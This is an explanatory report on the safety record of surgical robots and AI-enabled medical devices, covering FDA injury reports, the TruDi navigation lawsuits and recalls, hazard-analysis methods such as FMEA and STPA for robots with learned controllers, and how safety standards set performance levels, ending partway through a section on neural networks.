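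Alemzadeh and colleagues describe one such case, in which an electronic component failed during a robotic chest operation and the robot reported an unrecoverable error. The team was not adequately trained for this. The surgeon apparently chose to continue with someone moving the camera by hand instead of converting to a non-robotic operation. The operation became very long, the carbon dioxide that held the surgical space open escaped, and the patient was injured. Replacing the component would have prevented this accident, and better training or an earlier decision to convert might have prevented it too.

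Only five of the 144 reported deaths involved a technical problem. The researchers individually read the 86 death reports from before 2013. In half of them, the reporter attributed the death to the inherent risks of surgery, in 12% to the patient's history, and in 7% to mistakes by the surgeon or staff. The other 31% gave no usable cause. These explanations are the reporters' own, and nearly all of the reporters were companies with a stake in how the deaths were explained.

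From 2007 to 2013, heart, chest, head and neck surgery had 52 reported deaths per 100,000 robotic operations, compared with 6 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. Surgeons in the first group also abandoned the robot three times as often. Reported injuries differed much less, with 91 per 100,000 operations in the first group and 72 in the second, and this difference could be due to chance.

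Heart and chest operations are more complex, and surgeons in these fields used the robot less and had less experience with it, so the higher death rate does not show that the robot works worse in the chest than in the pelvis. The number of operations used to calculate the rate is also a rough estimate. The manufacturer did not publish separate figures for these specialties, so the researchers assigned them nearly all the operations left over from the other groups. To measure the robot's own effect, they would have needed similar patients who had the same operations without it, and MAUDE has no such comparison group.

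The number of reports can grow much faster than the number of operations, which matters when interpreting later reports. Between 2006 and 2013, annual reports rose about 32-fold, while annual operations rose tenfold. Nearly half of all the reports in the study arrived in 2013, including 938 of the 1,391 injuries. But when the researchers sorted injuries and deaths by the year of the operation, the rate had stayed roughly constant since 2007, at about 83 per 100,000 operations. Many of the injuries reported in 2013 must therefore have happened in earlier years.

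The researchers suggest several possible reasons for the surge. The manufacturer changed how it reported broken instrument cables in 2012, and in early 2013 the FDA and the news media raised concerns about robotic surgery. Lawsuits may also have prompted reports.

Even the higher numbers probably leave out most malfunctions. Hospitals that published their own data had malfunctions in 3% of operations on average, about six times the rate in MAUDE. Missing reports may not explain the whole gap, because these hospitals may also count minor faults that nobody has to report to the FDA.

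### Newer reports on da Vinci and hip-replacement robots

Good national figures for the years since 2013 are scarce. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot*, used 4,568 MAUDE reports from 2013 to 2023 and classed 2,084 of them (46%) as involving harm to the patient. Deaths and injuries made up 14% of reports in the earlier study, but the difference is not evidence that robotic surgery has become more dangerous. The researchers collected the reports to train a program that sorts them, and their collection cannot be complete, because more than 5,000 reports on surgical robots were filed in 2013 alone.

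Hip-replacement robots work differently from the da Vinci. Software plans the implant's position from a CT scan. The surgeon then touches landmarks on the bone with a tracked probe so that the software can match the scan to the patient, a step called registration. Most commonly, the surgeon then guides a robotic arm that holds the cutting tool and resists movement beyond the planned boundary. An error in registration can put the whole boundary in the wrong place, even if the arm follows it perfectly.

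Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, examined 521 reports from 2017 to 2021 on robots used in hip replacements. Of these, 77 described an injury to the patient and 38 a further operation or similar intervention. More than half of the problems were hardware failures during surgery, most often a broken handle or platform used to hammer the implant into place. In 63 cases the cup that forms the new hip socket was in the wrong position, and in 18 the cutting tool went outside its boundary.

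Software failed in only 52 cases, but it accounted for 32 of the 75 problems that led surgeons to finish by hand, more than any other cause. Typically, surgeons could not complete the registration or the camera lost its connection. Twelve reports described the robot moving unexpectedly, and eight of those operations continued without it.

Some hip robots can cut without the surgeon guiding them, but the study does not separate these from the rest. The study also gives no rates. Graefe and colleagues quote the FDA's warning that nobody can determine from MAUDE how often an event occurs.

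Court cases are another, smaller source of evidence. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) reviews 61 US malpractice cases from 2006 to 2021 and finds that most claims concerned human error rather than a malfunction. This is unsurprising, since malpractice suits concern what doctors did. The paper also lists a $700,000 settlement over a liver injury that followed a spontaneous movement of a da Vinci arm, though the settlement does not establish what moved the arm. For national figures on harm, the paper still relies on the data that end in 2013.

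### The TruDi navigation system

The most serious public allegations about AI in surgery concern the TruDi Navigation System, which shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head but does not move the instruments. According to Innolitics, which republishes FDA clearance documents, a magnetic sensor in the instrument's tip lets the system display the tip's position over a scan taken before surgery. The specification for one version permits a typical error of 2 millimetres, and Innolitics lists a bench-test result of 0.55 millimetres. Small errors matter because the carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain, runs close to the sinuses at the back of the nose.

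Acclarent (2021), then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced on September 30, 2021 that it had added machine learning to TruDi. One feature, TruSeg, identifies parts of the patient's anatomy in the scan. Another, TruPath, calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon selects.

By then, TruDi had been on the market for about three years, and Reuters found that the FDA had received eight reports about it, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. After the change, the FDA received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, the system had allegedly given surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Cerebrospinal fluid, which surrounds the brain, reportedly leaked from one patient's nose. In another case, the surgeon punctured the base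 of the skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Both stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had her operation on June 23, 2022, according to the AI Incident Database's *Erin Ralph*. Her surgeon, Marc Dean, was using TruDi while widening a sinus opening with a small balloon. Ralph's suit alleges that the system "misled and misdirected" him, that he injured a carotid artery, and that a clot then caused the stroke. Her lawyer told a judge that Dean's records showed he had no idea he was near the artery. Surgeons later removed a section of her skull to make room for her swelling brain.

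Dean also performed a similar operation on Donna Fernihough, which the AI Incident Database's *Donna Fernihough* dates to May 19, 2023. Her suit alleges that her carotid artery burst during surgery and that she had a stroke the same day. It also claims that Dean had warned Acclarent of unresolved problems before the launch, and that the company accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not establish whether Dean gave the warning, and a court order keeps the supporting material secret.

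A federal database shows that Acclarent paid Dean more than $550,000 in consulting fees through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. His lawyer said he could not comment because of patient privacy and the litigation.

Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits, which were still under way in February 2026, and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. It said there was no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI had caused any injury. Integra is right that the reports cannot establish a cause, but many of them do more than place the device in the operating room, because they allege that it showed a wrong position on the screen.

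### Did machine learning cause the rise?

The 8 reports and the 100 reports cover periods of different length. Eight reports in three years is 2.7 a year, and 100 in a little over four years is about 24 a year, so the annual number grew roughly ninefold. If surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often, the rate per operation did not change. Reuters gives no figures for sales or operations, so readers cannot tell whether that rate changed.

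Growth on that scale is possible for a fairly new product. The number of da Vinci operations per year grew tenfold in seven years, and the number of reports filed per year grew much faster. During that time, no machine learning was added to the robot, and injuries and deaths per operation did not rise.

More TruDi equipment may have been in use later, judging by recall records. In March 2019 the company recalled 14 suction instruments that made the system display the tip's orientation wrongly, according to RegDataLab, which republishes FDA data. In November 2021 it recalled 1,543, according to another RegDataLab entry. But these are counts of faulty instruments, and the 2019 recall covered only three production lots, so they are a poor substitute for sales figures.

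The recalls are a more important rival explanation. The 2019 fault happened before TruDi had any machine learning. The 2021 recall began six weeks after the AI launch and concerned incorrectly calibrated instruments. The company said the error could lead to carotid artery damage or a cerebrospinal fluid leak if the surgeon did not notice it. The later reports describe the same kinds of injury. RecallCheck's *FDA Device Recall #Z-2507-2024* records the company's recall of another 265 suction instruments in July 2024 for a similar fault.

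Software was at fault in at least one recall. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), one software version displayed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. The recall affected 141 systems, and hospitals had to stop using the curette with these systems until they installed a new version. The FDA listed the cause as "Software Design Change" and did not mention AI. None of this shows that a recalled instrument or the faulty software contributed to either stroke.

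A navigation system can show the instrument's tip in the wrong place because of poor calibration, a bad match between scan and patient, or an error in the tracking software, even when no learned model is involved. TruSeg could instead mislead a surgeon by marking the artery in the wrong place while the system shows the instrument correctly. The allegations mostly describe errors in the tip's position, which calibration faults could explain at least as well as machine learning could. But the 2021 package was also a software update, and a change made to accommodate the AI features could have disrupted the tracking even if the learned model worked as intended.

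Reporting habits may have changed too. The 2023 recall letter asked hospitals to report any problems, which would tend to bring in more reports. The lawsuits may also have prompted more reports. Publicity from the Reuters article cannot explain the increase, because the article appeared after the period it covers.

Changes in reporting explain the injuries less well than the malfunctions. A hospital might overlook a frozen screen and only later start reporting such faults, but a stroke during sinus surgery is difficult to overlook. The rise from one reported injury to at least ten therefore deserves more weight than the total number of reports, although greater use could still explain it.

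Acclarent and the hospitals could settle much of this with data they probably have. They would need the number of TruDi operations each month, by software version and by whether the surgeon used the AI features. Investigators could then remove duplicate reports and compare injuries per operation before and after the update. It would be better to compare hospitals that installed the update at different times, because publicity would affect all of them at once, while the new software would affect each hospital only after it was installed there.

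To explain an individual injury, investigators would need the system's logs of the raw sensor readings, the instrument's calibration, the match between scan and patient, and the anatomy and path shown on the screen. They could run the recorded data through both the old and new software. If only the new version showed the instrument or the artery in the wrong place, that would be strong evidence that the update was at fault. They could then disable the learned features one at a time to see whether those were responsible.

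### Recalls of AI devices

Recall data cover many devices but do not measure injuries, because a company may recall a product to correct a fault before it hurts anyone. The correction may be a software update. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database. They linked 60 devices to 182 recalls, of which 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance. That is about twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route, which usually requires no trials on patients.

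The 43% is a share of recalls; an AI device's chance of being recalled in its first year was about 3%. The researchers also counted each device separately when one recall covered several, so the 182 recalls do not represent 182 different faults.

The risk of recall was highest in the first year, even after the researchers allowed for different lengths of time on the market. They estimated that 96.6% of devices were still free of recalls after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. The adjustment matters because many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall, which could explain part of the early concentration in the raw counts.

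Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. This fits the idea that testing on patients' data finds faults early, although companies that skip validation may differ in other ways. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among 903 devices. Of those with no clinical performance study, 7.8% were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one.

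Most of these products are not robots. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that radiology accounts for 78% of the 1,357 AI devices with FDA clearance. The most common cause of recall in the 2025 study was a diagnostic or measurement error. Products that combine software with equipment are closer to surgical robots. Ren and colleagues found that 12.1% of these were recalled, compared with 2.1% of software-only products. A combined product can fail through a cable, a sensor or a battery as well as through its learned model, so its higher recall rate does not measure how often the AI fails.

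## Hazard analysis before a robot is used

Before a robot goes into use, engineers try to work out how it could hurt someone and what would prevent that, because injury reports and recalls come too late to protect the first people who work beside it. Most of their methods were developed when accidents usually began with a broken part, but a controller trained with machine learning can cause an accident even when every part of the robot works.

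A robot arm might pack parts at a bench while a worker refills the trays beside it. A learned controller determines the arm's movements, and a trained vision model checks images from a camera above the bench for people. When the model detects someone within two metres, the control software limits the arm to 0.25 metres a second. The worker's safety depends on this slowdown, so the vision model is part of the safety function.

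### Severity, exposure and avoidability

Engineers begin with a risk assessment. For each hazard, they judge how severe the injury could be, how often people come within reach, and whether someone who noticed the danger could get out of the way. They rate the risk as it would be without the safety function that is meant to reduce it, then use that rating to decide how reliable the function has to be.

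ISO's standard for safety-related control systems puts these judgements in a decision tree, with two possible answers for each. At full speed, the packing arm could permanently injure a hand. The worker comes within reach every few minutes and could not dodge in time. These answers lead to a required performance level of e, the highest. The required level would drop to d if the arm were slow enough for an alert worker to step back, and to c if the worker also came within reach only once a month.

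According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the older robot standards generally required level d for safety functions. The 2025 edition lists a default level for each function. Designers can accept that level or replace it with the result of a full risk assessment.

The risk assessment gives designers a reliability target for the "slow down" function. They need other methods to find out how the function could go wrong.

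### Failure modes and fault trees

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list a machine's parts or the steps of a job, write down how each could fail, and score every failure to decide what to fix first. Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*, describe a version for workplaces that people and robots share. It has scales from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, and the three scores are multiplied:

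risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A high detection score means the fault is hard to detect. Suppose the camera cable on the packing arm comes loose. The team might give the possible injury an 8 and the likelihood a 3, but detection only a 1, because the arm stops automatically when the picture disappears. The three scores multiply to 24. A camera mount that slowly bends, so that people appear farther away than they are, might have the same severity and likelihood but score 10 for detection because nothing checks it. Its scores multiply to 240, so the team should deal with the mount first.

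Multiplying the scores can give misleading results. Hamrikova and colleagues used only severity and likelihood in their demonstration, leaving out detection because scores for simulated faults would have looked more precise than they were. A fatal accident that could happen only in exceptional conditions scores 10 × 2 = 20, the same as a bruise in a familiar situation (4 × 5). A fracture with severity 7 and the lowest likelihood scores 7, which is low risk on their scale. They therefore require further protective measures for any hazard with a severity of 7 or more, whatever its total.

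The severity scores are partly based on measurement, because any contact force above ISO's limit for the body part touched scores at least 7. The likelihood scores are expert estimates, because there is too little accident history for robots that work with people. The researchers tried the technique only on a simulated workstation for assembling children's skateboards.

To build a fault tree, engineers start with one accident, such as the arm hitting a worker at full speed, and work back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. They multiply the probabilities of two failures if both have to happen. If either would be enough, they add the probabilities, which is accurate when both are small.

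Suppose the bench has a laser scanner as well as the camera, and each is independently out of order in one shift out of 1,000. Both are then out of order in one shift out of a million. A fault in the motor drive, which happens in one shift out of 10,000, could also keep the arm at full speed. Together, these failures occur in about 101 shifts per million. Nearly all of them come from the drive, so another sensor would barely reduce the risk.

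Multiplying the probabilities of failures is valid only if the failures are independent. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system for clearing smoke, but the battery malfunction also cut that system's power.

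### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Better data could fix a wrong probability, but FMEA and fault trees have a deeper limitation: engineers normally use them to search for failures. The Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, had sensors on its legs to detect the ground, and its computer was supposed to shut down the engines at touchdown. The sensors also produced brief false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but nobody had put them in the software requirements. According to Leveson and Thomas, the software shut down the engines while the lander was still 40 metres above the surface.

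The sensors, the engines and the computer all worked as designed. So did the weapons software in another of the handbook's examples. In a planned test, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna blocked the dummy's path, so the software automatically substituted a live missile that was in a better position. The driverless forklift that killed a worker in Washington State also moved as designed.

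Similarly, the vision model at the packing bench could miss a worker who crouches to pick up a dropped part, and the arm would continue at full speed. The camera, computer and motors would all be working properly, and the vision model would not have failed by ISO's definition.

An experienced team could add "vision model misses a person" to a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), or put it at the bottom of a fault tree. Hamrikova and colleagues' version explicitly includes human errors and poor communication between people and robots. But the team would then have to estimate how often the model misses someone without knowing when or why it does, and neither method helps much in finding that out.

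### STPA on the packing arm

Nancy Leveson, who had investigated the Therac-25 accidents, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for problems of this kind. Engineers who use it treat safety as a control problem. They look for commands that would lead to harm, then ask why a controller might give them even if nothing has broken.

They begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as injury to a person or damage to goods. Then they name the hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. This is narrower than ISO's usage, in which the moving arm is itself a hazard. An STPA hazard has to be a state the system should never enter, and an arm that never moves is useless. The packing bench might have two:

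- H-1: The arm moves faster than 0.25 metres a second within reach of a person.
- H-2: The arm drops a part where it could hit a person.

Engineers describe each hazard without naming a cause, such as a faulty camera, because that would narrow the search too early. They then reverse the hazard to get a safety constraint. For example, if the hazard is that a robot's arm exceeds 0.25 metres a second within reach of a person, the constraint is that the arm must never exceed that speed within reach of a person.

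Next, they draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) divides each controller into a process model, which is its current picture of the situation, and a control algorithm, which turns that picture into commands. At the bench, the process model contains the positions of people as the vision model reports them, and the control algorithm is the rule to slow down when someone is within two metres. The diagram also includes people, such as the worker with the emergency stop button. It can extend to managers and regulators, and researchers have applied STPA to companies that develop frontier AI.

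Engineers then take each command through four ways in which it can be unsafe. The table does this for "slow down".

| How the command is unsafe | What happens at the bench | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The software does not send it while a worker crouches beside the trays | H-1 |
| Given when it causes harm | The software sends it during a fast swing, and a heavy part slips out of the gripper | H-2 |
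| Too early, too late or out of order | The software sends it only when the worker's hand is already in the arm's path | H-1 |
| Too long or too short | The software lifts the limit when a tray rack hides the worker, who is still within reach | H-1 |

The risk of dropping the part is easy to overlook because slowing down seems safe. To reduce this risk, the designers might require gradual braking when the gripper holds a heavy part, so the arm would have to start slowing earlier.

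Engineers then write loss scenarios to explain how each unsafe control action could happen. In *Developing STPA Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) sorts these scenarios into four classes by where the control loop goes wrong. The controller may respond wrongly to accurate feedback, or the feedback itself may be bad. A correct command may not reach the motors, or the motors may receive it and fail to slow the arm.

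In the case of the missing command, the camera image clearly shows the crouching worker, but the vision model does not detect anyone. The process model is therefore wrong, and the algorithm applies its rule correctly but treats the area as empty. Thomas diagrams the lander's crash in the same way, with a computer that wrongly registered the spacecraft as on the ground.

The engineers still have to explain why the vision model missed the worker. They find that all its training images came from ordinary production, when people stand or walk, and none showed a worker crouching to clear a jam or pick something up. They had tested the model on images held back from the same collection, so it scored well without being tested on crouching workers. This difference between the training data and the conditions of use, called distribution shift, is particularly dangerous here because injury records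 link many robot accidents to the kind of unusual work that makes people crouch.

The engineers derive testable safety requirements from each scenario. The training and test images must include people who crouch, kneel or reach out from behind a rack. The engineers must measure detection separately for each posture, because a good average can hide a bad result for crouching. A laser scanner at shin height must also be able to slow the arm without using the vision model.

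The designers might consider reversing the command, so that the arm is slow by default and speeds up only while the software keeps confirming that the area is empty. This would protect the worker if the camera failed or a message got lost. Because the vision model would still classify the area as empty when the worker is crouching, the change would not protect them in that case, but the scanner would.

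### Two medical robots

The packing bench is an invented example, but researchers have used STPA on real robots. In a 2015 study, Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed the RAVEN II, a teleoperated surgical robot used in research. They identified three hazards: an arm or instrument moves to the wrong place or at the wrong speed or time, an arm or instrument collides with something or comes under excessive stress, and the robot stops responding during an operation.

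They then tested the robot's safety mechanisms by simulating 45 scenarios. They inserted faults into the control software 2,146 times while the robot repeated a recorded surgical movement. Most faults had no visible effect or stopped the system before it had fully recorded the result. In six scenarios, however, the safety mechanisms did not prevent an unintended movement of an arm or instrument. A constant false motor command made both arms jump so abruptly that their cables broke. Another 17 scenarios, mostly involving communication faults, left the robot stuck or unresponsive.

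RAVEN II has a separate safety processor that applies the brakes if the control software stops sending a regular signal. According to the analysis, this protection failed because the processor received no feedback from the motors or brakes, so it could not detect a dangerous motor command that the software had missed. The robot's original specification called for such feedback, but the version the researchers tested did not have it.

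This is the only one of the four applications described here whose researchers compared it with real accidents. They drew on almost 1,500 FDA accident reports to define the hazards, then matched their scenarios to two incidents with the da Vinci robot. In 2011, a surgeon did not have full control of a pair of forceps, and the patient had a small bleed. In 2012, repeated system errors forced a team to convert a pancreas operation to open surgery after three and a half hours. The match shows that the scenarios are realistic, but it is weaker evidence that STPA can predict unknown accidents, because the hazards came partly from the same database and the causes of the two incidents are only presumed.

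Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) studied MammoBot, an early prototype robot, in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*. Its two arms are designed to hold patients with limited upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray. Staff cannot hold patients themselves because of the radiation.

The team included a radiographer, roboticists, computer scientists and legal experts. They analysed technical faults with a method called SHARD, asking what would happen if each step were left out, done unnecessarily, done early or late, or done with a wrong value. They used STPA only for the actions of radiographers and patients. With it, they identified 35 unsafe control actions, 19 of which they rated as high hazards, and seven general kinds of user error. For example, even if the robot is working perfectly, a radiographer might accept a posture before the patient is still,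 or a patient might move away before the arms have returned to a safe position.

The researchers revised all 19 of the original requirements and added eight. STPA contributed to nine of the revisions and five of the additions, and the others came from SHARD alone. One original requirement was that the robot respond to a radiographer's command within a second. The revised version lets the robot carry out the command only after all safety checks have passed. A new requirement keeps the X-ray locked until the posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed.

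Most of these changes make the system depend less on people doing the right thing at the right moment, which seems sensible for a robot that a patient would encounter only once every three years. But nobody could check the list of 35 unsafe control actions against real accidents, because the researchers analysed a model of the procedure and no hospital had used the robot on patients. There is therefore no way to tell how many unsafe actions the team missed.

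### STPA for learned controllers

Neither study examined how a learned controller acquires its behaviour. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to autonomous or learning systems, and only two of them modelled the system's development as well as its operation. An analysis limited to operation might show that the vision model misses crouching workers, but it would not cover the decisions engineers made months earlier that caused the problem.

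Qi and colleagues therefore proposed DeepSTPA, which adds data preparation, training and evaluation to the control structure. In a DeepSTPA analysis of the packing arm, the engineers' choice of training images would be a control action, and leaving out images of crouching workers would be an unsafe one. The test results would be the feedback, and the analysts could ask why they had looked good.

The method also covers the individual layers of a neural network, but this part is less convincing. In the example of an emergency braking system for cars, one unsafe control action is that a layer's filter is too large to extract enough information from its input. Engineers can't tell from a diagram what size is too large, so they would have to find out by testing.

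The published example lists three kinds of harm and five unsafe control actions, including an incomplete definition of the reward used to train the controller. It doesn't give the total number of hazards found or compare the results with real accidents. Qi and colleagues rated their method as more comprehensive than ordinary STPA, but slower and more difficult. The extra findings are real, but putting more activities in the diagram produces them almost automatically.

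Controllers trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, are harder to analyse. During training, such a controller tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. Nobody writes a rule like "slow down within two metres", and the finished network may have no identifiable part that corresponds to one. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to such controllers. Analysts still identify losses and hazards, but they divide the task into phases instead of drawing the controller's internal structure. They then search for loss scenarios by disturbing the controller in each phase and recording when it fails. They use the results in further training.

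They tried this on a simulated delivery drone that had to fly through a forest. They defined three hazards, one of which was coming within 0.25 metres of an obstacle, and four unsafe control actions for the phase in which the drone avoids trees. They scored flights with a penalty of −5 × (0.25 − d) / 0.25, where d is the distance to the obstacle in metres. The penalty is zero at the 0.25-metre limit and reaches −5 at contact.

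With a single tree and no wind, the drone succeeded in all 20 flights. Its success rate fell to 95% in a wind of 4.5 metres a second, 55% at 9 metres a second and 40% at 18. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90%. The researchers concluded that the controller was safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres a second if the obstacles did not vary in size.

That conclusion is too generous. The windless flights all counted as successes, but the drone still came closer to the tree than the limit allowed, which meets the study's own definition of the hazard. Twenty flights are also very few. A controller that fails in 14% of flights would still complete 20 in a row about 5% of the time. The steep drop in success rate at higher wind speeds is much better established, and a single average would have hidden it.

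Senczyszyn and colleagues planned further training with more wind and a penalty for flying too close, but they do not report whether it helped. They worked only in simulation and did not compare the scenarios with real drone accidents.

### Objections and replies

Critics of STPA often point out that its results depend on who does the analysis. Hamrikova and colleagues cite studies in which finding the right causes relied heavily on the analysts' experience. At the packing bench, the method leads the team to ask why the software might wrongly treat the area as empty, but someone still has to think of a crouching worker. The experiments in RL-STPA do not remove this problem, because engineers choose which disturbances to test. A team that varied the lighting and the camera angle but not people's posture would miss the same accident.

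Thomas's *STPA Scenarios New Approach* proposes a more formal structure for loss scenarios, which aims to make the search for them more systematic and less dependent on the analyst. It divides the scenarios into four classes, which is meant to make gaps easier to find. For example, a team can notice that it has no scenario for a lost command.

Language models offer another way to widen the search, and they could also reduce the workload, which grows quickly. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. They gave GPT-4o, which newer models have far surpassed, a diagram of an aircraft's braking system and asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Reviewers judged 39 of the unsafe control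 actions and 49 of the scenarios correct and useful.

The figure for the scenarios is hard to accept as reported. Twenty-two of them concerned hazards that the researchers had included from systems other than the aircraft brakes being analyzed, and one of these described a satellite that could not collect scientific data. The reviewers still marked all 22 as correct and useful. The braking example also comes from the published STPA handbook, which the model may have seen in training. Most importantly, the study measured how many of the model's suggestions were good but not how many dangers it missed, which matters more for safety.

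STPA also produces no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas argue that probability calculations assume random failures, and that software and people do not fail randomly. For example, if the packing arm's vision model misses crouching workers nearly every time, the accident rate would depend mostly on how often people crouch near the arm, so it would be meaningless to add the model to a fault tree as a part that fails once in 10,000 hours.

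But a company with a limited budget has to decide which of 320 scenarios to deal with first. Analysts can rank them by the severity of the loss, as the mammography team did broadly, but not by likelihood. Tests like those in RL-STPA can provide some failure rates. To turn a 45% failure rate in a given wind into an accident risk, engineers also need to know how often that wind blows and how often a failure hurts someone. In practice, designers need STPA to identify the scenarios and a risk assessment to estimate how likely they are.

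No one can guarantee that an analysis is complete. A command can be unsafe in only four ways: it can be missing, harmful when given, badly timed or of the wrong duration. But there is no limit to the circumstances in which each might happen, and analysts never examine a command they left out of the diagram. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can also miss rare cases.

Leveson and Thomas write in their STPA handbook that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more. In some comparisons, analysts studied a system without knowing that it had already had an accident, and only STPA revealed the cause. Such tests are the best evidence for STPA, but the handbook gives no details of them and Leveson invented the method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. Leveson and Thomas also write that STPA costs much less than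 the older methods, but Hamrikova and colleagues decided against basing their own technique on it, partly because it takes so much time and expertise.

The hardest objection for learned controllers is that it can be unclear what counts as a command. At the packing bench, engineers can find the "slow down" message in the software. If one network turned camera images directly into motor speeds, there would be no such message, and slowing down would only be a pattern in those speeds. Senczyszyn and colleagues have this problem when they list "obstacle avoidance" as a control action, because the drone's network never issues a command with that name. Even at the packing bench, the analysts have to choose whether the vision model is part of the controller or part of its sensors. If they choose the controller, the crouching worker is a case of a bad response to good feedback, but if they choose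 the sensors, it is a case of bad feedback.

The choice matters little as long as somebody finds the scenario. A missing command is more serious, but engineers can work around it. They can define the hazard by the arm's speed and its distance from a person, which they can measure whatever the network does. They can also add a speed limiter outside the network and analyze its commands in the usual way.

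Each time the network is retrained, engineers have to review the loss scenarios, which may no longer be valid, and repeat the posture tests. The losses, hazards and safety constraints remain valid.

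## What safety standards and the law require of AI in machines

A hazard analysis lists dangers, but engineers mostly use safety standards to decide how reliable a stop must be and how far a robot must stay from people. A standard records what a committee of experts agreed was good practice at the time. Committees draw on accident reports and laboratory measurements, but nobody tests a whole standard by comparing factories that follow it with similar factories that do not.

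The experts who write robot safety standards often work for companies that have to follow them. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), Roberta Nelson Shea leads the international working group on industrial robot safety and is also an officer of the robot manufacturer Universal Robots. She has worked on robot safety for more than 45 years, and few people without such a career would know enough to lead the group.

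Committees can also get things wrong. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record that France formally objected to the standard for ride-on lawnmowers, citing data on accidents in which mowers tipped over. France also argued that a draft revision of ISO's basic standard for machine designers conflicts with EU law because it would allow alternatives to physical guards where guards are not practical.

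Following a standard is usually voluntary, but in the EU, the law presumes that a machine built to a "harmonised" standard meets the safety requirements the standard covers.

### How engineers calculate a performance level

Each performance level is a range for the probability that a safety function fails dangerously in an hour of operation. A light curtain fails dangerously if it does not react to a person, but not if it stops the robot for no reason. Level e requires a probability below 10⁻⁷ per hour, or less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours on average. Level d allows up to 10⁻⁶, level c up to 3 × 10⁻⁶, level b up to 10⁻⁵ and level a up to 10⁻⁴.

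Ten million hours is more than 1,100 years, so engineers calculate the figure from data on the parts. Take a contactor, the heavy switch that cuts power to the motors. Suppose 10% of contactors of one type fail dangerously within a million operations, and the robot's contactor operates 10,000 times a year. ISO's formula gives this mean time to a dangerous failure:

1,000,000 / (0.1 × 10,000) = 1,000 years

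That is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, slightly too many for level e. Engineers get a much lower figure by connecting two contactors in series, so that either can cut the power, and checking that both open when they should. They also have to show that a single cause, such as an overheated cabinet, is unlikely to disable both. To show this, the design must score at least 65 points on an ISO checklist.

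*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a Siemens calculation for an emergency stop. Siemens divides the function into detection (the button), evaluation (a safety controller with its input and output modules) and reaction (two contactors). The stop does not work if any of the three fails dangerously, so engineers add their probabilities of dangerous failure. The table gives the results in dangerous failures per billion hours, under ISO's standard and under IEC 62061, a parallel standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission.

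| Part of the stop function | ISO 13849-1 | IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| Evaluation | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Reaction | 1.45 | 7.30 |
| Total | 7.36 | 12.42 |

The ISO total is about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one dangerous failure in roughly 136 million hours, which is well within level e. Two-thirds of the total comes from the safety controller and its modules, so better contactors would make little difference.

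The two standards give considerably different figures for the individual parts. The figure for the same pair of contactors is five times worse under IEC 62061, probably in part because that calculation assumes that 10% of failures affect both contactors at once. The figure for the button is more than seven times better. Both totals are still far below the limit for level e, so the conclusion is sound, but the figures are model estimates and engineers should not read much into the decimals.

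### Why a neural network has no comparable failure rate

Contactors wear out more or less at random, and a manufacturer can test hundreds of identical ones. Design mistakes, by contrast, cause systematic failures. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, defines these as failures that follow deterministically from a cause and that people can eliminate only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or something similar.

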